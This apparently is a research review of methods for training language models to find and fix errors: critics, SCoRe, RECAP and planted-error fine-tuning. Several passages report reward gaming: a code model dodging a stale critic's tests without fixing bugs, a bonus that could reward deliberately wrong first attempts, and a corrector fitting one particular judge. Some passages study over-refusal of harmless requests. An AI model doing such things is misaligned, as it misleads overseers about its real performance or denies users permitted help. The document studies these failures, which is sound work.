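During training, the model receives a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, and the highest reward for fixing the proof. The trained model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad after many rounds of proof and review. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof.

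For code, a program can check the critic's claims. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic proposes a test that the code might fail, an outside validator runs it, and the critic and the code-writing model train together. The code-writing model reached 93.3% correct, compared with 92.1% when the critic stayed fixed. The fixed critic's tests had become minor variations of earlier ones, and the code-writing model avoided them by simplifying its output without fixing the bugs. *ExecuCritic* (2026) also ties its critic to test results. That critic was most reliable at flagging misused libraries, crashes, and type or numerical errors, many of which would show up as soon as someone ran the program.

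### How the reward creates false alarms

Even when a program checks every reported bug, the balance between rewards can produce false alarms. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small models on short Python functions, half correct and half with one planted error. For example, one altered function computed $a + (n-2)d$ instead of $a + (n-1)d$. A model could answer "correct", which always earned a reward of $b$, even for a buggy function, or it could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function should fail, which earned $r$ if the function did fail on it. The training rewarded "correct" without checking it because real tests also miss some bugs.

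If the model finds a working input with probability $p$, answering "buggy" on a buggy function pays $pr$ on average. The basic prediction is that the model keeps reporting bugs if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

and otherwise learns to call everything correct. In the experiments, no run with a ratio above 1 ended that way.

A very high ratio caused the opposite failure. At a ratio of 3, the models reported 93% and 87% of the buggy functions, but recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct ones, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, they recognised correct functions about as often as before. Calling a correct function buggy was never rewarded, so the false alarms must have come from training on the buggy functions. An adjustment that makes "buggy" more likely for one function also makes it more likely for others.

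The most extreme result came from training one model only on buggy functions. Within 30 steps, it was judging none of the correct functions to be correct. This result is directly relevant to training with planted errors, because a critic that practises only on flawed work can earn its reward without learning to recognise correct work. Each of these findings comes from a single run per model.

### How good critics are now

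Recent models can review code without special critic training, but they still miss many bugs. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write short Python functions and selected 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Terra then reviewed these and 150 correct functions without seeing the hidden tests. It flagged 10.7% of the defective functions in a single review. Over eight reviews of each function, it flagged 30.0% of the defective ones at least once, along with 16.0% of the correct ones.

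If every defect had had the same 10.7% chance of discovery in each review, eight reviews would have found

$$1 - (1 - 0.107)^8 \approx 60\%$$

of them. The actual figure is half that, so the reviews mostly found the same defects again. False alarms would also be a problem in practice. If one function in ten were defective, eight reviews of 1,000 functions would flag 30 defective functions and 144 correct ones.

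The low detection rate is not entirely due to the critic. Dong selected bugs that some tests had already missed. Of the 57 defective functions that none of the first three groups of reviewers flagged, two model raters judged that 44 failed on behaviour the task description didn't specify, which reviewers could not be expected to recognise as wrong.

The reviewer's instructions also change the results a great deal. Dong added one sentence asking the reviewer to find what the visible tests didn't cover. Over eight reviews, this raised detection by about 31 percentage points and false alarms by about 21. In a separate study of scientific code, the reviewer saw one step of a larger program. When the instructions described the task as solving the whole research problem, eight reviews flagged 87.7% of defective steps and 68.7% of correct ones, sometimes because a step did not solve the whole problem.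 When the instructions described only that step as the task, the figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%.

Some apparent false alarms are correct. In Dong's studies of scientific results and data, the reviewer flagged several supposedly clean items that contained mistakes Dong had made while preparing them.

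## Letting the model practise on errors as they arise

A model can learn to correct itself through reinforcement learning, without written corrections or critiques. It attempts a question, continues after any mistakes, and receives a reward if its final answer is right. Because the mistakes are the model's own, they change as it improves, whereas a fixed set of demonstrations goes out of date. Self-play on bugs is similar, except that a generator plants the errors.

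The turning point was SCoRe, a method that Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in September 2024 in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had a model attempt each problem twice. Before the second attempt, the model read an instruction to correct any error in its solution, without being told whether there was one.

In one of their examples, $n$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder of $(n+2)(n+4)(n+6)$. The model reduced this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt it replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying, got 24, and gave the right remainder, 3. It did not identify the error in its first attempt.

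### Why recorded corrections failed

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and built two training datasets from its answers. For one, they kept only the records in which a wrong first answer became right. For the other, they paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also made a second version of each dataset, adding pairs in which both answers were right to teach the model to leave correct work alone.

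| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
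| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. Before training, the model's score fell 11 points when it reviewed its answers, because it spoiled far more answers than it fixed. Fine-tuning mostly reduced the number of right answers it spoiled and hardly increased the number of wrong answers it fixed.

One cause was distribution shift. During training on the paired answers, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, but worse at correcting its own new first attempts. Training had changed the model's errors, so they no longer matched the recorded ones. A programming experiment shows the same pattern. Fine-tuning on paired answers raised the share of another model's faulty programs that the model could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the fine-tuned model reviewed its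 own programs on a different test, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

The other cause was behaviour collapse, Kumar and colleagues' term for when the model learns to repeat its first answer with few or no changes. The fifth row of the table shows the extreme case, where no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

Letting the model practise on its own errors solves the first problem but not the second. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward only the second answer, both answers improved, but the second improved no more than the first. A model can earn this reward by correcting a bad first answer, or by writing a good first answer and copying it. The model learned to copy, which scores as well as correcting on the training problems.

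### Two stages and a bonus

SCoRe makes copying less attractive. In its first stage, the model tries to maximise

$$r_2 - \beta D,$$

where $r_2$ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise, and $D$ measures how far the model's first attempts have drifted from those of the original model. A large $\beta$ keeps the first attempts almost as they were, so the model can earn more only by writing better second attempts.

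In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and there is a bonus for improvement:

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, two right answers score 2, correcting a wrong answer scores 3, two wrong answers score 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −1. In principle, a model could therefore score higher by deliberately getting the first attempt wrong and then correcting it. There is little sign that this happened. First-attempt accuracy rose on MATH, and on HumanEval, a programming test, it fell only from 53.7% to 52.4%, or two problems out of 164.

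Each part of the method improved second-attempt accuracy on MATH. Accuracy was 64.4% with the full method, 62.6% without the bonus, 61.4% without the first stage, and 58.4% when fine-tuning on successful corrections replaced reinforcement learning in the second stage. The 1.8-point gain from the bonus amounts to nine of the test's 500 problems.

### What the 15.6 points consist of

SCoRe is best known for improving self-correction by 15.6 points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval. These figures are changes in the accuracy gap between the model's first and second attempts, not in final accuracy. On MATH, the second attempt was 11.2 points less accurate than the first before SCoRe and 4.4 points more accurate after it. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing that loss, and prompting the untrained model differently had already reduced the loss to 1 point. On HumanEval, the second attempt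 was 3.0 points more accurate than the first before SCoRe and 12.2 points more accurate after it, and final accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

The biggest change on MATH was that the model turned fewer right answers into wrong ones. It did this to 30% of its right answers before SCoRe training and 2.3% after. The share of wrong answers it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

Comparing SCoRe with the same kind of training on single attempts gives a fairer measure of what self-correction adds. Single-attempt training reached 61.8% on the first attempt and SCoRe reached 64.4% on its second, so revising added about 2.6 points but required writing two solutions. Revising can still be a good use of computing time. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 for revisions raised it by 10.5. Kumar and colleagues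 trained only one round of correction, so further rounds might add less.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Most developers then took a simpler approach, letting the model write one long chain of thought and rewarding it if the final answer matched the answer key. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how DeepSeek's models began to reflect on their work during such training, although nobody had programmed them to. In late 2025, Shao and colleagues called this the conventional approach for mathematics. It was enough for the best models to get nearly perfect scores in competitions that grade only final answers.

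As in self-play on bugs, training usually compares several attempts at the same problem. Each solution $i$ gets a score called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

$R_i$ is the solution's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in the group. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right solutions more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable. If a right solution contains a mistake and its repair, both become more probable. Mistakes should still become rarer overall, because they appear more often in solutions that fail.

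This reward doesn't favour repairing errors over avoiding them, and models seem to learn mostly to avoid them. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They counted everything after the first candidate answer in each chain of thought as reflection. Over 90% of reflections only confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

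Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model's first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3.

These numbers understate checking because confirming a right answer is the correct outcome, and because a repair made before the first candidate answer counts as part of the first try. Such early repairs may well be common. According to *FoE* (2026), 67.1% of the corrections in reasoning models' first solutions were genuine, while 32.4% changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic. Genuine corrections were less common in later solutions, and reflection removed only a small part of the errors overall.

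Supervised training did not teach reflection any better. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on correct chains of thought written by Qwen3-8B. They varied how many of the chains contained a wrong answer and its correction, from none to all. The Llama model followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one 5.0% of the time when trained on no such chains and 5.3% when trained only on them. For the Qwen model, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%.

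### When a good second look weakens the first

In a system that answers, looks for more evidence and answers again, rewarding the final answer can have the opposite effect. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, explain why with a short formula. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $\rho$ the share of wrong ones that the second look repairs, and $\delta$ the share of right ones that it spoils. The share of final answers that are right is

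$$\rho + (1 - \rho - \delta)\,a.$$

If the second answer corrects 40% of wrong first answers and spoils 10% of right ones, a gain of 10 points in first-answer accuracy adds only 5 points to the final score. As the model gets better at repair, it gains less reward from being right the first time. Rewarding only the improvement between the two answers is worse, because the expected reward, $\rho - (\rho + \delta)a$, falls as first answers get better. Here $a$ is first-answer accuracy, $\rho$ is the share of wrong answers corrected, and $\delta$ is the share of right answers spoiled.

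Lin and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about videos from selected frames. Rewarding the final answer changed the effect of the second look on one test from −0.3 to +0.5 points, while first-answer accuracy stayed at about 60%. Kang and colleagues found nearly the reverse, probably because the video model can fetch new frames before its second answer, while a mathematics model that rereads its own work gets no new information.

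Lin and colleagues address this by rewarding the first answer for its own correctness, and they give that reward more weight whenever first-answer accuracy drops below a set floor. The second answer receives a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong first answer and a penalty of 1.5 for spoiling a right one. Combined with measures that protect the first answer from side effects of training the second, these rewards raised first-answer accuracy by 4.1 points and final-answer accuracy by 3.7 points, averaged over three tests, compared with rewarding the final answer alone.

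Another way to isolate repair is to have every attempt in a group work on the same mistake. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart, look at the result and revise the code. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model writes one draft and then eight revisions of it. Because all eight start from the same draft, differences in reward can come only from the revisions. A second stage trains drafts and revisions together.

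When the existing model Qwen3-VL-8B revised its code, its average score rose by 1.5%, but the gain came from fixing code that had crashed. Revision lowered the score by about 1% on charts that had already worked. Tang and colleagues' own model improved those charts too.

### Rewarding the check itself

Practice at solving problems does not reliably make a model better at judging solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared training for the two skills. They rewarded one copy of each model for solving mathematics problems and another only for judging whether its own solutions were right. In every batch, half of the solutions to judge were right and half were wrong, so a model could not score well by calling everything wrong.

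They then had the models judge solutions by a different model:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems did little to improve checking in the two smaller models, but it helped the largest model almost as much as training to check did. The gap between the two kinds of training may therefore shrink in models larger than these, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

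Surprisingly, training models only to check solutions made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% over six tests when trained to check and 38.9% when trained to solve, and the version trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave an average of 40.3%.

Chen and colleagues also gave the models partial solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted mistakes. The models trained to check reached the right answer from these more often than the others did. They had practised only on their own errors, so the skill carried over to planted ones. Developers usually hope for the opposite, that practice on planted errors will help a model fix its own.

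All this depends on having an answer key to identify the correct solutions. A model's own judgements are a poor substitute. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that when a model is rewarded based on its own judgements of its work, it becomes too lenient and the rewards inflate unless developers take steps to prevent this.

### A planted opening and a free continuation

RECAP combines planted errors with reinforcement learning. It starts some of the model's chains of thought with a flawed opening, lets the model continue on its own, and rewards it if the final response is good. Peng, Chen and colleagues published the method in October 2025 in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* and revised the paper in August 2026.

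The planted openings contain flawed reasoning about safety, in favour of helping with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones that merely look dangerous. For example, when a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, the planted reasoning is that the request is unsafe and the model should refuse. After ordinary training, the model follows this reasoning and refuses, but after RECAP it goes on to explain how to stop the program.

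Without such training, models tend to follow whatever opening they get. Peng and colleagues gave several models the first 200 words of reasoning from a small, rather unsafe model. The share of safe responses from a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 72% to 35%. On mathematics problems, openings from the same small model lowered the larger model's accuracy from 89.8% to 82.8%.

Leaving out a limit on the size of each update, RECAP's objective is

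$$J = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \sum_{t > \ell} A_i \, \frac{\pi(y_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t})}.$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$, $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability from before the update. $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage over the others in its group, and $N$ is the number of tokens counted. The planted opening is $\ell$ tokens long, and $\ell$ is 0 when there isn't one. Starting the sum after the opening applies the same loss masking to reinforcement learning, so the model never trains to write the flawed part.

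The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that look harmful, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the safety prompts got a planted opening of 500 words, which a different model had written, and the mathematics problems got none. The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The figures are percentages of safe, helpful or correct responses:

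| Test | Llama-8B, ordinary | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, ordinary | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same, with a planted opening | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Disguised harmful requests (Fortress) | 68.9 | 86.8 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Harmless requests (XSTest) | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
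| Harmless requests (Fortress) | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 82.2 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

Peng and colleagues report average relative gains of 12.3% (about 10 percentage points) on direct harmful requests, 21.0% (about 15 points) on disguised ones and 7.8% (about 6 points) in helpfulness. Part of the helpfulness gain comes from avoiding a drop caused by ordinary training, which had lowered Llama-8B's score on XSTest from 90.4 to 78.0.

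The rows for disguised requests matter most because these tests had no planted openings. Practice at recovering from someone else's bad reasoning evidently carried over to reasoning the model had started itself, though this took time. On one of these tests, the ordinary method was ahead early in training, and RECAP overtook it later.

### What the opening has to be like

Peng and colleagues varied the planted openings in a smaller experiment with only the safety prompts. In the most informative comparison, they replaced the flawed openings with sound ones. Models trained with sound openings were less safe than models trained with no openings. A model that starts from good reasoning can earn its reward by continuing it, so it learns little. This comparison, a control that many of the classroom experiments lacked, indicates that the flaw itself produces the benefit.

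One possible reason is that flawed openings keep more prompts useful for practice. The training discards any prompt on which all attempts succeed, and models soon handle plain harmful requests almost perfectly. Adding a flawed opening makes the same request difficult again.

Safety was highest when a moderate share of the prompts had planted openings and fell when all of them did, because the model then never practised starting its own reasoning. Larger shares also made the model less helpful. Results improved as the openings were lengthened from 100 to 500 words, but both safety and helpfulness declined at 700 words. It mattered little which model wrote the openings. Those from a small Llama model trained a Qwen model about as well as those from a Qwen model did.

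The recovery also lasted through repeated attempts to undo it. After three rounds, 97.4% of RECAP's responses were still safe, compared with 69.7% after ordinary training. On five kinds of disguised request that were absent from both models' training, RECAP scored higher than ordinary training (79% to 88%, compared with 52% to 71%) but still left considerable room for failure.

It is less clear that RECAP works by teaching the model to check its reasoning. On WildJailbreak, 74.2% of the RECAP-trained model's chains of thought contained self-reflection, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training. But in another test, where the model could not reason before its final response, 98.1% of Llama-8B's responses were still safe after RECAP, compared with 70.3% after ordinary training. Written reflection can't explain that result, so the model may partly have learned to judge the request afresh,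 regardless of the reasoning that precedes its response.

That would be much harder in mathematics. A model can often tell from a request alone that reasoning towards helping is wrong, but it can't tell from an equation alone that the fourth line of a solution contains a mistake. Peng and colleagues did not train on flawed mathematical openings, and they leave open which flawed solutions would be useful as openings.

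### Self-made errors in a model that can erase

A diffusion language model starts from a text full of blanks and fills in many of them at once. It chooses the words in each step independently of one another, so they may not fit together. LLaDA2.1, a model of this type, therefore has an editing step in which it can overwrite words it has already placed.

Its developers trained the editing step by replacing words in ordinary text with random ones, such as "capital" with "banana", and having the model restore the original. In use, however, the model has to edit its own plausible mistakes. Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, replaced most of the random errors with self-generated ones. The current model fills in blanks in a real text, and its guesses stay in place. The model then trains to replace the wrong guesses with the original words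 and keep the correct ones. About 5% of the filled positions still get a random word.

Yao continued the training of a small version of LLaDA2.1 in this way, using LoRA and 50,000 English educational web pages:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edits per 100 tokens before | Edits per 100 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 43.7% | 44.6% | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.4% | 84.0% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
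| CMATH (school maths, in Chinese) | 82.3% | 87.8% | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 30.0% | 30.0% | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The model edited less and was right at least as often, which suggests that many of its earlier edits were unnecessary or harmful. Before the new training, it correctly worked out in one problem that a bus travels 1,440 kilometres, but gave the answer as 4,440. Afterwards, it answered 1,440. Most of the gain on CMATH came from cases like this, where the model had reasoned correctly but given the wrong final number.

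The experiment does not show that self-generated errors are better than random ones. Yao compared the new model with the original, not with a model trained on random errors in the same 50,000 pages, so the extra training could explain some of the improvement. On CMATH, the new model's answers were also over 50% longer and needed about two and a half times as many computing steps.

### Planted errors first, natural ones second

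Developers can also train a model on planted errors first and natural ones afterwards. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CECOR*, where models use evidence to correct false claims. They split a true claim into reasoning steps, put an error into one step, and rewrote the result as a single false sentence. After filtering out unusable sentences, they fine-tuned small models to turn the false claims back into the true ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on false claims from fact-checking datasets, with higher rewards for corrections that fitted the evidence, stayed close to the original claim and read well.

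GPT-4o mini provided the reward, and it was also one of three models that judged the results. These are the scores of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on two tests, where 1 is the best possible:

| Judge | HOVER, planted errors only | HOVER, both stages | FEVEROUS, planted errors only | FEVEROUS, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
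| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Scores rose with all three judges, but they rose most with GPT-4o mini, so the model had partly learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. The pattern is clearer for a 1-billion-parameter model on HOVER. Its score rose from 0.34 to 0.62 with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but fell from 0.60 to 0.58 with Gemini.

The planted errors still affected the results after the second stage. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the filtering, the smaller model's final score on HOVER, as judged by GPT-4o mini, was 0.48 instead of 0.62, even with the same second stage. A better start evidently made the later practice more productive. But the method that produced the training data also planted the errors in the HOVER test, and the natural errors in the second stage were made by people, not by the model. Both stages also used only false claims,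 so the model got no practice in leaving true claims unchanged.

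## Does practice on planted errors carry over to a model's own errors?

CECOR trained models on planted errors first and natural ones second, and it scored only the finished corrections. In December 2025, Wu and colleagues trained small models to correct only planted errors, then measured separately how often the models corrected planted and natural errors.

### A planted carry error

The three models were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, which have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The two tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and solving a 4×4 Sudoku, where every row, column and 2×2 block must contain each of the numbers 1 to 4 once.

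For each task, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each model. They trained the first only on error-free solutions. For the second, 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by its correction, and the rest were error-free.

The researchers chose the multiplication errors by reading through mistakes made by a fine-tuned Qwen model and by an older Gemma model that they left out of the final tests. Half of the planted addition errors are carry errors. To make one, the program finds a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carried digit, and changes the 9 to a 10 or the 10 to a 9. The other addition errors change one or two digits at random or shift the result by up to 100.

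When the task is to multiply 1,234 by 5,678, a correction trace with a carry error goes like this:

1. Correct steps: the solution multiplies 1,234 by 8, 7, 6 and 5, which gives 9,872, 8,638, 7,404 and 6,170.
2. Planted error: the next step adds 9,872 and 86,380. In the leftmost column, the 8 and a carried 1 make 9. The program treats this as 10, so the sum becomes 106,252 instead of 96,252.
3. Recognition: "Ah! I made a mistake."
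4. Repair: the solution adds the two numbers again and gets 96,252.
5. Correct steps: two more additions lead to the product, 7,006,652.

Loss masking leaves out the planted error, so the model trains on everything except step 2.

The Sudoku solutions fill in only cells where a single number is still possible. Half of the planted errors are invalid moves, most of which break a rule of the puzzle. The other half fill in a cell while more than one number could still go there, which counts as an error even if the guess turns out to be right.

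### Planted errors caught, natural errors missed

On 1,000 new multiplication problems, training on planted errors raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points for all three models. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma. The multiplication gains were small partly because Qwen already got 92% of the problems right after error-free training, which left little to correct. After the same training, Llama got only 2% right, so it may have been too weak at arithmetic to make good corrections.

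Wu and colleagues then tested correction separately. They cut off a solution right after its first error and had the second copy of the model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the next step was "Ah! I made a mistake", and as repaired if the step after that was right. Some of the errors came from the planting program, and the others were natural errors that the first copy had made while solving problems.

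| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Repaired | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |

The natural errors came from the tested model's sibling, not the tested model itself. The two copies started out identical and trained on similar solutions, so they probably make similar mistakes, but the tested model might recognise more or fewer of its own. Wu and colleagues didn't count false alarms, so the test doesn't show how often the models reported a mistake after a correct step.

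Qwen's Sudoku accuracy rose by about 10 points. If the model recognises only 8% of natural errors, though, repairs could have added at most 8 points, even if it had previously failed every puzzle. Unless it is much better at recognising its own errors than its sibling model's, some of the gain must have come from making fewer errors in the first place.

### The training errors matched the natural ones

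In multiplication, the drop doesn't seem to be due to planted errors being unlike natural ones. Wu and colleagues collected 100 attempts containing a mistake from each model trained on error-free examples, then had the planting program generate 10,000 wrong versions of the step where the first mistake occurred. These included the exact wrong number the model had written for 95.3% of Qwen's mistakes, 99.0% of Gemma's and 96.0% of Llama's.

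That is a less demanding test than it appears. One of the program's methods replaces two neighbouring digits with random ones, and it uses this method for 20% of the errors in additions. A five-digit answer has four pairs of neighbouring digits, and each pair can take 100 values, so any particular replacement has a probability of

$$\frac{0.20}{4 \times 100} = 0.05\%.$$

The program would produce it about five times in 10,000 tries. Almost any slip that affects one digit or two neighbouring digits would therefore count as covered, even if the program rarely planted it.

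A second measurement is more convincing. The program gave the exact natural error a probability above 15% in about 70% of Qwen's attempts and 30% of Gemma's. In practice, only carry errors are that probable, because the other methods spread their errors over many possible numbers. So most of Qwen's natural mistakes were of the kind it had practised correcting most, yet it repaired only 40% of its sibling's errors.

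Wu and colleagues report no such check for Sudoku, where recognition fell furthest. The planted Sudoku errors may have been unlike the natural ones, which could explain much of the drop.

### Why familiar errors are still hard to correct

The same wrong number can be easy or hard to correct depending on how it came about. A planted error lands on a step chosen at random, and the model can do most steps correctly. A multiplication has seven steps. If they are all equally difficult, Qwen's accuracy of 92% implies that it gets each one right with a probability of

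$$0.92^{1/7} \approx 98.8\%.$$

A model that ignored the wrong number and redid the sum would therefore repair about 99% of planted errors, which is the rate Qwen achieved. But a natural error always occurs at a step that a nearly identical model has just got wrong, so redoing the sum is much less likely to help.

Redoing the sum could even account for some of the 40% that Qwen did repair. The two copies were trained on different data, so the second would have got some of the first copy's failed steps right without seeing an error. Wu and colleagues didn't have the second copy attempt those steps from the last correct line, so their results don't show how much the correction training added.

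Recognition may suffer from a related problem, in which the model learns to react to improbable steps rather than to errors. Planted errors are random, so they are usually improbable to the model, and improbability is a reliable sign of an error in the training data. A natural error in this experiment was the sibling's most probable next step, so a model that relied on improbability would miss it. This explanation fits the results for Gemma and for Qwen on Sudoku, but nobody has tested it directly.

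Neither explanation accounts for Qwen's multiplication results. The model recognised 78% of natural errors but repaired only about half of those. If it had recognised these errors by redoing the calculation correctly, it would also have had the right answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned separate ways of computing a step and checking it, without learning to use the check to change the computation.

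The model often flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong number again. The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how often this happened. One puts it at 25% of the cases where the model failed to fix the error. According to the other, the model almost always repeated the error when it had recognised it but not fixed it, which would be over 60% of the failures.

Wu and colleagues also had the models pick their next tokens more randomly, which would help if the right step were almost as probable as the model's first choice, but repair rates hardly changed. Giving the recognition and repair steps more weight in training didn't help either.

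Larger models also have trouble repairing errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, without training them to correct errors. It identifies the failure to notice errors as the main weakness, but the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that training can increase attempts at correction without making them more successful. The experiment altered a model's internal activity to make it drift off topic. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that start off topic, admit it and then answer the question, with the off-topic part masked. The more of these examples they included, the more often the model restarted its answer, but its success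 rate didn't rise. This is weak evidence about ordinary mistakes, because the interference continued while the model tried to correct itself.

### Why correction traces worked elsewhere

These results seem to conflict with those of Ye and colleagues, whose models improved greatly after training on planted errors. Raczkowska and colleagues fall in between, with a gain of about 4 points in writing database queries. The three experiments differed in many ways at once:

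| | Ye and colleagues | Raczkowska and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Untrained model | Existing programming model | Existing general and mathematics models |
| Size (parameters) | 124 million | 1.5 billion | 1 to 1.5 billion |
| Training data | About 39 billion tokens | 9,135 examples | About 40,000 solutions |
| Planted error | A quantity that can't be computed yet | A later step of the same solution | A wrong number, or an invalid or premature move |
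| Errors per 100 correct steps | Up to 100 | Roughly 10 to 100 | About 7 (multiplication) |
| Main gain | 78% to about 95% on the hardest problems | 54.7% to 58.7% | Under 5 points, or about 10 on some Sudoku tests |

The starting point probably isn't decisive, since full training of an existing model worked in both successful projects. LoRA's poor results in those projects don't explain the difference either, because Wu and colleagues don't mention using LoRA and report a learning rate typical of full fine-tuning.

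The amount of data could matter more. Wu and colleagues' settings imply about 40,000 solutions of at most 1,024 tokens each, for a total of at most 41 million tokens. That is nearly a thousand times less than Ye and colleagues used. How many planted errors the models were trained on is also unclear, because the paper mentions about 100,000 incorrect steps but its settings imply about 20,000. However, Raczkowska and colleagues got their gain from even fewer examples, so a small dataset doesn't rule out success.

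A less obvious difference is how densely the errors were planted. In Wu and colleagues' multiplication data, one solution in five had errors, with 2.5 on average, and each solution had seven correct steps. That comes to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 2.5}{7} \approx 0.07$$

errors per correct step, equivalent to a retry rate of just under 0.07. Ye and colleagues saw only modest gains at such rates. With masking, their average accuracy rose from 91.8% without errors to 93.1% at a rate of 0.05 and 94.8% at 0.1. Wu and colleagues' small gains in multiplication are therefore roughly what the earlier study would predict for so few errors. They varied where in a solution the errors appeared, but report no experiment with a higher share.

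The kind of error probably matters too. Ye and colleagues' wrong sentences stop before giving a value, so the context never contains a wrong number for the model to copy. The rule that exposes the error also helps the model choose the right step, because it shows which quantities are ready to be computed. In a multiplication, however, the wrong number is already in the context, and knowing that 106,252 is wrong doesn't tell the model what the sum should be.

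The Sudoku results support this. Filling in a cell before the other numbers determine it is the same sort of mistake as starting on a quantity too early. When Wu and colleagues planted only invalid moves, the models didn't learn to correct errors. When Wu and colleagues also planted premature moves, two of the three models gained about 10 points.

Ye et al. and Raczkowska et al. mainly measured final accuracy, so neither study shows how many natural errors their models repaired. Ye et al. did count uses of the BACK token, which their models produced much more often in solutions that ended up wrong than in those that ended up right. The models evidently detected that something had gone wrong in hard problems, but often failed to recover. A model trained on planted errors may therefore reach high accuracy and still be poor at correcting natural errors.

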